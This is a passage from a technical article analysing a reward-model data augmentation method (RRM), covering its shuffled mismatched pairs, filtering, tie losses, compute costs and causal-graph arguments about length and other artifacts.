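            yield i["prompt"], a, b, 1.0   # 8 non-contextual
        for a, b in combinations(borrowed, 2):
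            yield i["prompt"], a, b, 0.5   # 6 neutral
```

The sample code that Liu and colleagues published does not include the check for shared prompts. Without it, a response written for the prompt could be mislabeled as a mismatch. If every prompt has six pairs, about six records per shuffle draw a response from a record with the same prompt, regardless of the dataset's size, so the check rarely matters in a large dataset but matters more in a small one.

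Shuffling has an advantage over drawing donors at random for each record, because it uses every record as a donor exactly twice and so borrows every answer equally often. In the original data, a preferred answer has one win and no losses. After 14 pairs are added per record, it has five wins, four losses and six ties, while a rejected answer has four wins, five losses and six ties. These tallies are so close that the answers alone no longer predict the label well, so the new pairs should weaken artifacts.

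### The labelling rules and a worked example

Liu and colleagues describe an answer as contextual to a prompt if both come from the same record. Three rules then cover every triplet:

- If both answers are contextual, keep the original label.
- If only one answer is contextual, it wins.
- If neither answer is contextual, the label is a tie.

Take three invented records, with the wine question as the current record.

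| Record | Prompt | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $i$ | How do I get red wine out of wool? | Blot it, then soak it in cold water. | Try cold water. |
| $j$ | Plan three days in Lisbon. | Alfama, then Belém, then Sintra. | See the old town. |
| $k$ | What is 15% of 80? | It is 12. | About 10. |

The method adds these 14 pairs, all under the wine prompt:

| | First answer | Second answer | Label |
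|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blot it, then soak it in cold water. | Alfama, then Belém, then Sintra. | First wins |
| 2 | Blot it, then soak it in cold water. | See the old town. | First wins |
| 3 | Blot it, then soak it in cold water. | It is 12. | First wins |
| 4 | Blot it, then soak it in cold water. | About 10. | First wins |
| 5 | Try cold water. | Alfama, then Belém, then Sintra. | First wins |
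| 6 | Try cold water. | See the old town. | First wins |
| 7 | Try cold water. | It is 12. | First wins |
| 8 | Try cold water. | About 10. | First wins |
| 9 | Alfama, then Belém, then Sintra. | See the old town. | Tie |
| 10 | Alfama, then Belém, then Sintra. | It is 12. | Tie |
| 11 | Alfama, then Belém, then Sintra. | About 10. | Tie |
| 12 | See the old town. | It is 12. | Tie |
| 13 | See the old town. | About 10. | Tie |
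| 14 | It is 12. | About 10. | Tie |

In rows 5 to 8, the winner is an answer that was rejected in the original data. Liu and colleagues justify this by assuming that a rejected answer is still acceptable, since a language model usually wrote it in reply to that prompt. The assumption fails for some records, such as those where the rejected answer is unsafe.

Rows 9 and 14 each place both of a donor's answers under a new prompt, turning the gap test into training data. Rows 10 to 13 combine answers from two donors, and these answers usually differ in subject as well as quality. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses only pairs from a single donor, taking two answers to one question and labeling them a tie under an unrelated question.

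### Filtering out the easy pairs

A trained reward model learns very little from most of the 14 pairs. "It is 12" is so obviously not about wool that an ordinary model may already give the stain advice a 97% chance of winning. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) makes the same point about models that score single steps of a solution, noting that wrong steps drawn at random from other problems are often too easy because they are unrelated to the one being solved.

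Liu and colleagues therefore run their ordinary reward model on a random half of the new pairs. They keep a pair if

$$|\hat{P} - P^*| \ge 0.2$$

where $\hat{P}$ is the predicted probability that the first answer wins and $P^*$ is the target: 1 if the first answer should win, 0 if the second should, and 0.5 for a tie. The table applies the filter to five of the pairs above, with invented predictions.

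| Row | Target $P^*$ | Prediction $\hat{P}$ | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 | Discard |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | Keep |
| 5 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Keep |
| 13 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.12 | Discard |
| 11 | 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.43 | Keep |

The filter keeps row 2 because the model picks the right answer with too little confidence. It keeps a non-contextual pair when the model gives the right answer at most an 80% chance of being preferred, which for a Bradley-Terry model means that answer's reward exceeds the other's by at most 1.39. It keeps a neutral pair when the model gives either answer at least a 70% chance, a reward gap of at least 0.85. Srivastava and colleagues, who use the same threshold, describe the remaining pairs as those on which the first model is uncertain or wrong. That description fits the non-contextual pairs but not the neutral ones. Neutral pairs are ties,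 so an uncertain prediction is correct, and the filter discards the pairs on which the model is unsure and keeps those on which it has a clear preference.

Under the cross-entropy losses described below, the distance also equals the size of the push that the pair would exert on the ordinary model if training continued, so the filter drops pairs with a push below 0.2. A new model starts without the ordinary model's knowledge, so the dropped pairs would have taught it something early on, but it can learn much of the same from the original data.

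About 1.7 million pairs, roughly 35% of the 4.9 million scored, passed the filter. Together with the original 700,000, they make a training set of 2.4 million. The scored half contained about 2.1 million neutral pairs, which could in principle account for every pair that passed, and an ordinary reward model has little reason to predict ties because its training data contain none. The 35% therefore doesn't show that the ordinary model failed to recognise on-topic answers a third of the time. Anyone repeating the method would benefit from counting the pairs of each kind that pass.

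Indirect evidence suggests that many non-contextual pairs also remained after filtering. Adding a random half of the non-contextual pairs to the original data, without a filter, would leave winners longer than losers on average, by a fifth of the original difference. Liu and colleagues found that winners in the filtered data were slightly *shorter* than losers, probably because the ordinary model had learned to favour length. It was right about many pairs in which the record's own answer was longer, so the filter discarded them. It was wrong or unsure about pairs in which the borrowed answer was longer, so those stayed.

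Selecting for disagreement also keeps mislabeled pairs, because a good reward model disagrees with wrong labels. A value of 0.2 is a sensible starting point, but the right threshold is still an open question, and Liu and colleagues name filtering as a subject for future work.

### Training settings

The original 700,000 pairs come from a public mixture of eight preference datasets, assembled for *RLHF Workflow* (2024), a guide to training with human feedback. The largest source, UltraFeedback, contributed 340,025 pairs before cleaning. The makers of the mixture deleted pairs whose two answers had similar scores, because those labels were the most likely to be wrong. The data therefore contain few pairs of nearly equal answers, and the neutral pairs are the only ties.

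Liu and colleagues start from Gemma-2-9b-it, an open Google model with nine billion parameters that can already follow instructions, and train it as a pairwise ranking model. They use the same settings for the ordinary model and for the RRM:

- one pass through the data (one epoch)
- the AdamW optimiser, with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$
- 128 pairs per batch

Liu and colleagues chose these values by grid search and found that one epoch worked best. Srivastava and colleagues use the same optimiser, learning rate and single epoch, but double the batch size to 256 and start from about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs. After filtering, they have about 3.5 times as many pairs as they started with, close to Liu and colleagues' ratio of 3.4.

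### What the extra data costs

At 128 pairs per batch, the ordinary model trains for about 5,500 steps and the RRM for 18,750. The RRM's final training run therefore takes about 3.4 times as much compute as ordinary training, if the answers are of similar length.

The full method takes more computation because it also needs the first model and the scoring pass. As a rule of thumb, training on a text takes about three times as much computation as scoring it, so scoring 4.9 million pairs takes about as much as training on 1.6 million. Adding the first run of 0.7 million and the final run of 2.4 million brings the total to the equivalent of training on 4.7 million pairs, nearly seven times the computation for the ordinary reward model alone.

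Published running times give a rough idea of how many days training would take. Srivastava and colleagues report 10 to 16 hours on eight A100 chips for models of two to nine billion parameters, with roughly 210,000 pairs. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) took about 10 hours on eight H200 chips to train a reward model on the same Gemma model, using 70,000 pairs for two epochs. At either speed, a nine-billion-parameter model would take seven to eight days to train on 2.4 million pairs and about two days on 700,000. *LRHP* (2024) reports a faster rate, with one epoch on 849,000 preference pairs taking just over 36 hours on eight A800 chips. At that rate, the larger run would take a little over four days. Model size, answer length and software all affect these times, so they are only good for judging whether the job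 takes days or months.

Filtering takes much less compute with a Bradley-Terry model. It scores each of the six answers under prompt $i$ once, and subtraction then gives all 15 reward gaps. A pairwise ranking model has to process the prompt and two answers again for every pair. *RLHF Workflow* also prefers a Bradley-Terry model for ranking many answers to a prompt, because the compute grows only in proportion to the number of answers. Scoring six answers takes about as much compute as one training step on a pair, which processes two answers with three times the compute for each. Filtering all 9.8 million pairs would therefore take about as much compute as the first training run, less than half of what the pairwise model needs to filter half of them. The filter would keep the pairs that are hard for the Bradley-Terry model, which may differ slightly from those that are hard for the pairwise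 model.

### Training a pairwise ranking model on ties

The usual loss expects a winner, and a neutral pair has none. A pairwise ranking model handles this easily, because its output is already a probability. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to "A", and let $t$ be the target. The cross-entropy loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -t \log p - (1-t)\log(1-p)$$

and its gradient with respect to the log-odds $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ is

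$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z} = p - t$$

With $t = 1$, this is the ordinary loss for a pair that "A" should win. With $t = 0.5$, the gradient is zero only at $p = 0.5$. If the model gives "A" a 93% chance in row 11, the gradient is 0.43 and training lowers $p$. If it gives "A" a 20% chance, the gradient is −0.3 and training raises $p$. The target for a tie stays at 0.5 when the two answers are swapped, so neutral pairs also discourage a preference for one position.

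The loss on a tie never falls below 0.69, even when the prediction is perfect. A reward model trained with neutral pairs will therefore have a higher training loss than one trained without them, so comparing their training losses doesn't show which model is better.

Some training software accepts only "A" or "B" as a label. One workaround is to enter each neutral pair twice, with opposite labels. Picking the label by a coin toss gives the same gradient on average, but with more noise. Similarly, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) prove in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* that if human annotators must choose a winner and split their ties at random, an answer's share of the labels equals its chance of winning outright plus half the chance of a tie. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes earlier work on ranking chatbots from user votes that also counts each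 tie as half a win and half a loss.

Liu, Ge and Zhu also show that random labels can bias a Bradley-Terry model. Forcing people to pick a winner in close comparisons they would call ties makes the fitted reward gaps too small. Neutral pairs avoid this problem because they are always labeled as ties and their intended gap is zero.

### Training a Bradley-Terry model on ties

A Bradley-Terry model outputs scores, and its formula has no place for a third outcome. Write $g$ for the reward gap between the two borrowed answers. The simplest solution is to use the same half-and-half target:

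$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{half}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(g) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-g), \qquad \frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\text{half}}}{dg} = \sigma(g) - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

This is the pairwise loss with $g$ in place of the log-odds. Srivastava and colleagues use it for their tied pairs, which they weight the same as the rest. As printed, their tie term has an extra minus sign, which would favor large gaps, although their stated aim is a gap near zero.

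Lu and colleagues chose a different solution when they re-ran the RRM method in Bradley-Terry form as a baseline for their own. They penalised the square of the gap:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sq}} = \lambda g^2, \qquad \frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\text{sq}}}{dg} = 2\lambda g$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 1/8$, the two losses are nearly the same for small gaps, apart from a constant, because $\mathcal{L}_{\text{half}} \approx 0.69 + g^2/8$. They differ greatly for large gaps, because the half-and-half gradient never exceeds 0.5, while the squared penalty's gradient keeps growing with the gap.

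A further option is to replace the Bradley-Terry formula with one that includes ties. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, work out two such models from the statistics of the 1960s and 1970s. They apply them to DPO, but the formulas depend only on the gap, so they work for a reward model too. In the Rao-Kupper model, a judge declares a tie when the perceived difference is below a threshold $\alpha$:

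$$P(\text{first wins}) = \sigma(g - \alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = (e^{2\alpha} - 1)\,\sigma(g-\alpha)\,\sigma(-g-\alpha)$$

The Davidson model makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. Chen and colleagues set the constants of both models so that two equally good answers tie half the time. For Rao-Kupper this gives $\alpha = \log 3 \approx 1.10$, and for Davidson the formulas reduce to

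$$P(\text{first wins}) = \sigma(g/2)^2, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 2\,\sigma(g/2)\,\sigma(-g/2)$$

In both cases the loss on a neutral pair is $-\log P(\text{tie})$, which is lowest at $g = 0$. The table compares the gradients at three gaps, starting with the smallest gap at which a neutral pair passes the filter.

| Tie loss | Gradient | $g = 0.85$ | $g = 3$ | $g = 6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-and-half | $\sigma(g) - \frac{1}{2}$ | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
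| Squared, $\lambda = 1$ | $2g$ | 1.70 | 6.00 | 12.00 |
| Squared, $\lambda = 1/8$ | $g/4$ | 0.21 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| Rao-Kupper | $\sigma(g+\alpha) - \sigma(\alpha-g)$ | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Davidson | $\sigma(g/2) - \frac{1}{2}$ | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.45 |

Under the Bradley-Terry loss, the gradient on an ordinary preference pair's reward gap never exceeds 1 in magnitude. With the squared penalty and $\lambda = 1$, a single neutral pair with a gap of 6 produces a gradient twelve times that limit. A few such pairs in a batch could dominate the update and shrink all the reward gaps, including those that reflect real differences in quality. A developer who uses the squared penalty should therefore start with a small $\lambda$ or cap the gradient.

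The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models also change the loss on pairs that do have a winner. Under Rao-Kupper, such a pair with a gap of zero gets a push of 0.75 instead of 0.5, and training widens the gap for longer. This partly offsets the pull of the ties toward zero. However, the threshold describes how often people fail to see a difference, while neutral pairs are labeled ties by rule. If a developer let the model learn $\alpha$ from data with no other ties, its value would mostly depend on how many neutral pairs the data contain.

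Chen and colleagues also added pairs of nearly equal answers to DPO training for translation and summarisation, labelling the marginally better answer the winner, and the trained models got worse. The Rao-Kupper and Davidson versions, trained on the same pairs labelled as ties, avoided the loss in quality. Unlike neutral pairs, these ties were between answers to the right prompt, but the result is still a reason not to label the donor's preferred answer the winner just because the software requires one. For a Bradley-Terry reward model, the half-and-half loss is the easiest choice to defend because it has no constant to tune, its gradient is bounded, and it gives a neutral pair the same target it has in the pairwise model for which Liu and colleagues designed the method.

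## What the mismatched pairs teach

Liu and colleagues derive the added pairs from a causal account of how preference labels arise, and use the same account to argue that training on these pairs removes the influence of artifacts. The argument doesn't prove this, because a model can still prefer the longer of two on-topic answers after learning to label every added pair correctly. It can't predict those labels from the answers alone, but it can get them all right by checking which answers are on topic.

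### The causal graph

A causal graph joins variables with arrows, and an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. The graph that Liu and colleagues draw has six variables:

- $X$, the prompt
- $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, the two answers
- $S$, the contextual signal, a number for how much better one answer meets the needs of the prompt than the other
- $A$, the artifact, a number that depends only on the two answers
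- $C$, the preference label, which is 1 if the first answer wins and 0 if the second does

The prompt and the answers influence $S$, the answers influence $A$, and $S$ influences $C$. Under hypothesis $\mathcal{H}_0$, $A$ does not influence $C$, and under $\mathcal{H}_1$ it does. Liu and colleagues consider a reward model good if it behaves as $\mathcal{H}_0$ describes. In the three-part score, $S$ is roughly the gap in $m$ and $A$ is roughly the gap in $b$, with the added assumption that nothing in $b$ deserves a reward.

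They use d-separation, a rule for reading off a graph which variables must be independent. Two variables can be related only if a path of arrows connects them, and the arrows can point in either direction. Under $\mathcal{H}_0$, for example, length and the label are related because the answers affect both length and $S$, and $S$ affects the label. Holding a variable on the path fixed normally blocks the path, so among pairs with the same $S$, length doesn't help predict which answer won. The exception is a collider, a variable where two arrows on the path meet head to head. A collider blocks the path by default, and holding it or something it influences fixed opens the path. A set of variables d-separates two others if it blocks every path between them, and those two are then independent given the set.

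Under $\mathcal{H}_0$ the graph implies two such relations:

$$A \perp C \mid (Y_1, Y_2) \qquad\text{and}\qquad A \perp C \mid S$$

The relation on the left means that, given the two answers, the artifact adds no information about the label. The relation on the right means that among pairs with equal contextual signal, the artifact doesn't predict the winner.

Liu and colleagues use each relation to construct training data. They create neutral pairs by keeping both answers and changing the prompt, which changes the label. They create non-contextual pairs by keeping the winning answer and changing the losing one, which changes the artifact but not the label.

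### The two propositions

Proposition 3.1 states that ordinary training data cannot always distinguish $\mathcal{H}_0$ from $\mathcal{H}_1$. The proof is the limiting case of perfect correlation mentioned earlier, and the algebra is short. Leaving out the noise, let the label follow

$$P(C=1) = \sigma(\beta_s S + \beta_a A + \alpha)$$

and suppose that $A = cS + k$ in every pair, with $c > 0$. Then

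$$\beta_s S + \alpha = (\beta_s - c)\,S + A + (\alpha - k)$$

The artifact has weight 0 on the left side and weight 1 on the right, but both sides predict the same label for every pair.

The positive claim, Proposition 3.2, is that if a reward model trains on both the original and the added pairs, there is no arrow from $A$ to $C$. Liu and colleagues give a two-sentence proof by contradiction. If the arrow existed, the two independence relations would fail, which contradicts how the added pairs were made.

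Both relations cause problems for the proof. If the artifact $A$ is length or bold type, the two answers completely determine it. Given the answers, $A$ is therefore constant, and a constant is independent of everything. The first relation then holds under both $\mathcal{H}_0$ and $\mathcal{H}_1$, so it can't rule out the arrow. The proof of Proposition 3.1 avoids this by adding random noise to $A$, but a word count has no noise. Liu and colleagues also assume that the data are "faithful" to the graph, meaning that the arrows imply every independence in the data. An artifact determined by the answers breaks that assumption whenever the arrow exists.

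The second relation has content because it would fail if annotators favored the longer of two equally good answers, which is the kind of bias the method is supposed to fix. But the merged training set still contains the original pairs with their original labels. Suppose it holds 100 original pairs whose answers are equally good, of which the longer answer won 70, and 300 neutral pairs, where $S$ is also zero. Counting each tie as half a win, the longer answer now wins $70 + 150 = 220$ of 400, or 55%, so the dependence on length has shrunk but not disappeared.

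Even if the labels were perfectly clean, there would be a further gap, because $C$ is the label in the data and the graph has no variable for a trained network's output. Srivastava and colleagues use separate nodes for the true reward and the learned reward model. In their graph, the true reward depends only on the prompt and the qualities that matter, while the learned reward may also depend on spurious features, and the goal of training is to remove that dependence. Lu and colleagues also give the reward model its own node. Proposition 3.2 is about how the labels are generated, so it doesn't support the stronger description in Liu and colleagues' conference slides, of learning an "artifact-free reward model".

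### Four wins and four losses

A better argument for the non-contextual pairs needs only counting. Because every record serves as a donor twice, each answer wins four non-contextual pairs and loses four before filtering. Let $f(y)$ be any feature of an answer alone, such as its length, its number of emojis or whether it opens with "Sure". Summed over all the non-contextual pairs,

$$\sum \big[f(\text{winner}) - f(\text{loser})\big] = \sum_y (4 - 4)\,f(y) = 0$$

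Winning and losing answers therefore have the same average length, number of emojis, and value of any other feature computed from the answer alone, so nobody has to list the artifacts first.

This gives an exact lower bound on the loss of a Bradley-Terry model that ignores the prompt, so that its reward is just $b(y)$. The sum above, with $b$ in place of $f$, shows that the model's average reward gap on the non-contextual pairs is zero. The loss $-\log\sigma(\text{gap})$ is a convex function of the gap, so its average is at least its value at a gap of zero, which is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. The model can therefore do no better than chance on these pairs, and it does worse if it gives different rewards to the two responses in any pair.

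The model in the earlier example, which had learned only which answers won, gave every preferred answer $b = 3$ and every rejected answer $b = -3$. Its loss was 0.002 on ordinary data, but it averages 1.85 on a record's eight non-contextual pairs. The two answers have equal $b$ in four of those pairs, the right answer leads by 6 in two, and the wrong answer leads by 6 in the other two.

The bound is weaker for the pairwise ranking model that Liu and colleagues use, because it could in principle memorise that one particular answer beats another. Preventing this would require the data to contain the same two answers under both of their prompts, with the label reversed. The method seldom produces this, because it keeps only the pairs under the current record's prompt, and two records borrow from each other only a few times in an entire dataset. Still, the shuffle decides at random which of two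 answers is borrowed, so no general rule about answers can do better than chance. With a single pass through the data, the model also has little opportunity to memorise.

A model therefore has to use the prompt to predict these labels, but it doesn't have to use much of it. The donor is a random record, so it is nearly always enough to recognise a difference in topic, such as an answer about Lisbon paired with a prompt about wool. Srivastava and colleagues make this criticism when comparing the pairs with their own method. They argue that contrasting a relevant answer with an irrelevant one gives a model a baseline understanding of relevance but doesn't help it distinguish between two relevant answers that differ in, say, accuracy.

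The pressure against artifacts also fades as the model gets better at spotting the topic. Let $t$ be the bonus that the model gives an on-topic answer, and let the gap in $b$ between the two answers vary around zero with variance $v$. For small $v$, the artifact preference raises the average loss by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(t)\big(1-\sigma(t)\big)\,v$$

The factor $\sigma(t)(1-\sigma(t))$ is 0.25 with no topic bonus, 0.045 with a bonus of 3 and 0.0025 with a bonus of 6. At a bonus of 6, a preference for length raises the loss by only about a hundredth as much as it did at the start. The released models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested could already recognise random mismatches very reliably, so a new reward model probably reaches this stage early in training.

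### What the neutral pairs add

The neutral pairs don't have that weakness, because neither answer gets the topic bonus. The tie label pulls the reward gap between the two borrowed answers toward zero. Across many unrelated prompts, the prompt-related part of that gap roughly averages out, so most of the lasting pull is on the gap in $b$. The strength of the pull depends only on how far the model is from predicting a tie, regardless of how well it judges relevance.

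In an example from Srivastava and colleagues, the original question asks about the themes of *The Chances*, a seventeenth-century comedy. Both answers list much the same themes, but one ends with a summary sentence. The method replaces the question with one about whether a programmer needs different code for two kinds of serial cable, and labels the answers a tie. If the reward model had learned to reward closing summaries in general, it would still score the answer with the summary higher, and the tie label would penalise the model for doing so.

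In training, Mao and colleagues use non-contextual pairs to make prompt-related gaps large and neutral pairs to make prompt-free gaps small.

In the simple model behind Proposition 3.1, the label depends on a weighted sum of $S$ and $A$. A neutral pair has $S = 0$ and an artifact that varies from pair to pair, but the target is always one half, so the model can fit these pairs only by setting the artifact's weight to zero. The conclusion of Proposition 3.2 therefore carries over to a trained model if the model adds the artifact's contribution to the signal's and never lets one depend on the other, but a large neural network doesn't have to combine them this way.

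### A rule that fits every added pair and still favours length

Consider a reward model that looks at the topic first:

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} T + \lambda\,\ell(y) & \text{if } y \text{ is on topic for } x \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\ell(y)$ is the length of the answer, and $T$ and $\lambda$ are positive. The own answer wins every non-contextual pair, by at least $T$. Both answers in a neutral pair score zero and tie. If $T$ is large, the loss on the added pairs is about as low as it can go.

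In the stain-removal example, this rule gets all 14 added pairs right, but it can fail when both answers are about wine on wool. For example, one answer might be "Blot it, then soak it in cold water," and the other "Soak the jumper in hot water and bleach for an hour, scrub it hard with a stiff brush, then tumble dry it on the highest setting." The second answer would ruin the jumper, but the rule ranks it higher because it's longer. None of the added pairs could have corrected this, since each contains at least one answer about something else.

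Training won't necessarily end up at the length rule, because the original pairs also reward accuracy and helpfulness, and a model that scores those qualities will fit the pairs better than one that counts words. But only the original pairs can distinguish "longer on-topic answers win" from "better on-topic answers win." If length and quality were perfectly correlated in those pairs, adding the mismatched pairs would leave the two rules exactly as hard to tell apart as they were in Proposition 3.1.

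Srivastava and colleagues count a nearly identical rule as a success. If a reward model has wrongly learned to reward bullet points, it learns from the tie labels to do so "only if the content of the answer is relevant to the query". This helps little when the reward model is in use, because best-of-n and reinforcement learning mostly compare relevant answers with each other. Their theoretical analysis allows for this problem, since the learned reward can contain products of a real quality and a spurious feature, such as a preference for length that applies only to relevant answers. They try to remove those products with pairs of on-topic answers that differ in one real quality.

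Lu and colleagues object that augmentation methods rely on added examples and never measure how far an answer fulfils the intention behind the prompt. The topic-first rule shows why this matters, since the labels on the added pairs indicate whether an answer came from the prompt's own record, which is only a small part of fulfilling the prompt's intention.

The rule also complicates the idea of a prompt-free reward. Because most prompts are unrelated to either answer, the rule gives a long answer and a short one nearly the same score when averaged over all prompts. The simple convention for splitting the score therefore assigns almost all of the rule's length preference to $m$, the prompt-related part. Mao and colleagues' definition gives more weight to the prompts that were likely to have produced both answers. Both answers are on topic for those prompts, and the longer one wins under all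 of them, so the length preference counts as prompt-free. This classification seems more useful. Their practical estimate draws prompts at random and then reweights them, so whether it gives the same result depends on how closely the weights follow those likelihoods.

Tests with random prompts miss the same flaw. Under an unrelated prompt, both answers' scores fall to zero and the gap between them disappears, so the model passes both the level test and the gap test. A prompt that reverses which answer is preferred, while keeping both on topic, would reveal the flaw.

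If the added pairs leave the judgement between on-topic answers to the original data, accuracy on ordinary held-out pairs should change little. Srivastava and colleagues trained an RRM on their own data and tested it on held-out pairs from the same source. Accuracy rose from 74.55% for the ordinary pairwise model to 75.20% for the RRM, and from 74.60% to 74.75% for the Bradley-Terry versions. These small changes are consistent with this explanation, but they are weak evidence for it, because a model that had exchanged some of its reliance on length for better judgement might score the same.

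### Why the bias might shrink anyway

The topic-first rule shows what the added pairs permit, and a real network may not learn it. The simplest reason for optimism is dilution. Suppose again that the two answers in every pair differ in length by the same amount, and that the model has a single length preference which applies to every pair alike. The longer answer wins about 60% of the original 700,000 pairs. Among the added pairs, assume for now that it wins half, counting a tie as half a win. After adding 1.7 million of them, the longer answer's share of wins is

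$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.6 + 1.7 \times 0.5}{2.4} = 52.9\%$$

The best-fitting gap is the log-odds of that share.

| Training data | Longer answer's share of wins | Best-fitting length gap |
|---|---|---|
| 700,000 original pairs | 60.0% | 0.41 |
| With 1.7 million balanced pairs added | 52.9% | 0.12 |
| With all 9.8 million added pairs, unfiltered | 50.7% | 0.03 |

In the harsher example, where the longer answer wins 80% of the original pairs, diluting the data with 1.7 million balanced pairs would remove most of the bias, reducing the gap from 1.39 to 0.35.

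This result depends on the model having a single length preference, though. Suppose the model instead has two weights, where $\beta$ rewards length in every answer and $\gamma$ rewards it only in on-topic answers, and that all the added pairs are neutral. The reward gap due to length is then $\beta + \gamma$ in an original pair and $\beta$ in a neutral pair. The best fit is now $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.41$, so the bias among on-topic answers is exactly as large as before. Although the original pairs make up only 29% of the merged data, the model still sees each of them once, so $\gamma$ has as many opportunities to grow as it would in ordinary training.

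Real networks probably fall between the two cases. A network scores all answers with one set of parameters, and what it uses to detect length on a question about wine is likely to overlap with what it uses on a question about cables. Lowering the reward for length on one should therefore lower it somewhat on the other, particularly in a single pass through the data, which may end before the network has learned to treat the two kinds of question separately. Nobody seems to have measured how strong this overlap is.

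The overlap can also weaken useful preferences. A neutral pair can label a clear, well-argued answer and a muddled one as equally good, which lowers the reward for clarity as well as for length. A network that shares heavily between on-topic and off-topic answers would lose some of both rewards. The original pairs can restore the preferences they strongly support, and they presumably support clarity more than length.

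The filter discards non-contextual pairs that the ordinary model already gets right with confidence, so it keeps those in which the borrowed answer had features that the ordinary model rewards. Suppose that the ordinary model gives an on-topic answer a bonus of 3, and that the gap in prompt-free reward $b$ between the own answer and the borrowed one is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 2. A pair survives if the total gap is at most 1.39. About 21% of pairs do, and in those the *borrowed* answer leads on prompt-free reward by 2.7 on average. Training on the surviving labels thus penalises whatever the ordinary model had learned to overvalue, including artifacts that nobody thought to look for. The surviving neutral pairs have a similar effect, since in those the ordinary model scored one irrelevant answer clearly above the other.

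This works only for biases that appear when the answer is irrelevant to the prompt. If the ordinary model already favored bold type only in relevant answers, it would score bold and plain irrelevant answers the same, and the filter would not detect the bias.

The filter changed the balance of answer lengths in the training data. In the original mixture, winners are longer on average in three of the eight sources (SHP, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback), which supply more than half of the pairs. Much of the imbalance is among the shortest answers, which are rejected more often than chosen. Some of that is probably fair, because a very short answer often leaves out what the person needed. In Liu and colleagues' filtered data, winners were slightly shorter than losers on average, and the longer answer won about as often as the shorter one.

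Balanced pairs could only have brought the longer answer's share closer to 50%. For the share to reach exactly 50%, the longer answer must be chosen in fewer than half of the added non-contextual pairs. Liu and colleagues don't report how many of the 1.7 million pairs are non-contextual. The longer answer would have to be chosen in 45.9% of the non-contextual pairs if all 1.7 million are, 41.8% if half are, and 30% if only 350,000 are. Each of these rates is plausible for a filter built on a model that favours longer answers.

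A balanced total is still a poor guide to how the reward model behaves, because it combines two cases that a network can easily tell apart. When both answers are on topic, the longer one wins 60% of the time, but when one is off topic, the longer one wins less than half the time. A network could learn to favour length in the first case and penalise it in the second, which would fit the merged data better than if it ignored length.

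Some of the pressure seems to carry over to on-topic answers, since Liu and colleagues' policies produced shorter answers when the RRM guided them. Leaving out the neutral pairs hardly changed those lengths, which suggests most of the effect came from the filtered non-contextual pairs.

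## Choosing which other prompt to borrow from

Shuffling selects donor prompts without regard to subject, so a question about wine stains on wool usually gets an answer about something else. A developer can instead choose donors that resemble the current prompt. The borrowed answer then shares the topic, and the reward model can reject it only by using the details of the request. But the more alike the two prompts are, the more likely the borrowed answer is to suit the current prompt too, in which case the label is wrong.

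### How much a random donor can teach

Liu and colleagues' random pairs are even easier because their data is so varied. Judging by the sizes of the eight source datasets before cleaning, about 74% of random donors come from a different source than the current record. The borrowed answer then often differs in genre as well as topic. For example, a Reddit reply may appear under a prompt from a safety dataset.

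A reward model can learn to spot mismatches this large without training on any mismatched pairs. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model with the Bradley-Terry loss on 6,667 ordinary HelpSteer2 pairs. In five training runs, 87 to 92% of answers scored higher under their own prompt than under all four random wrong prompts, compared with 20% by chance. The prompt-free reward cancels in this test because the answer stays the same. A non-contextual pair compares two different answers, so a long, polished answer about Lisbon could still outscore a curt one about wool.

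The filter keeps pairs of that kind, but it can't make the donor prompts more similar to the original prompt. If 70 of the 700,000 prompts are about removing stains, a random donor for the wine question will be one of them about once in 10,000 draws. Nearly all the non-contextual pairs that pass the filter are therefore hard because the borrowed answer is attractive rather than because it is almost relevant.

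### Contrast instructions

Researchers had tested reward models on similar prompts before RRM. *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "What does RAM stand for in computing?" and the same question about ROM. The answers are "Random Access Memory" and "Read-Only Memory". The questions differ by one letter, but each answer is wrong for the other.

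The Contrast Instructions benchmark contains such examples from four datasets: Stack Exchange answers, translations, news summaries and paraphrases of tweets. It pairs prompts whose sentence embeddings have a cosine similarity between 0.75 and 0.9. The lower limit removes unrelated prompts, and the upper limit removes prompts that mean the same thing. Each prompt comes with the answer that people preferred.

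Call the two prompts $x_A$ and $x_B$ and their answers $y_A$ and $y_B$. The benchmark counts how often each of two inequalities holds:

- Response consistency: $r(x_A, y_A) > r(x_A, y_B)$
- Instruction consistency: $r(x_A, y_A) > r(x_B, y_A)$

Response consistency uses a non-contextual pair whose donor prompt is similar to the original. A model that scores only the answer prefers the same answer under either prompt, so it gets 50% if each pair is tested under both. Instruction consistency is the level test with a similar wrong prompt, so prompt offsets affect it. Shen and colleagues expected reward models to do better on response consistency because training compares answers but never prompts.

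They trained reward models separately on each dataset, starting from LLaMA-7B, an open language model from 2023. The table gives percentages averaged over the four datasets. The human figures come from three of the paper's authors, who voted on 100 examples.

| | Response consistency | Instruction consistency | Accuracy on ordinary test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Standard reward model | 53.6 | 49.4 | 75.6 |
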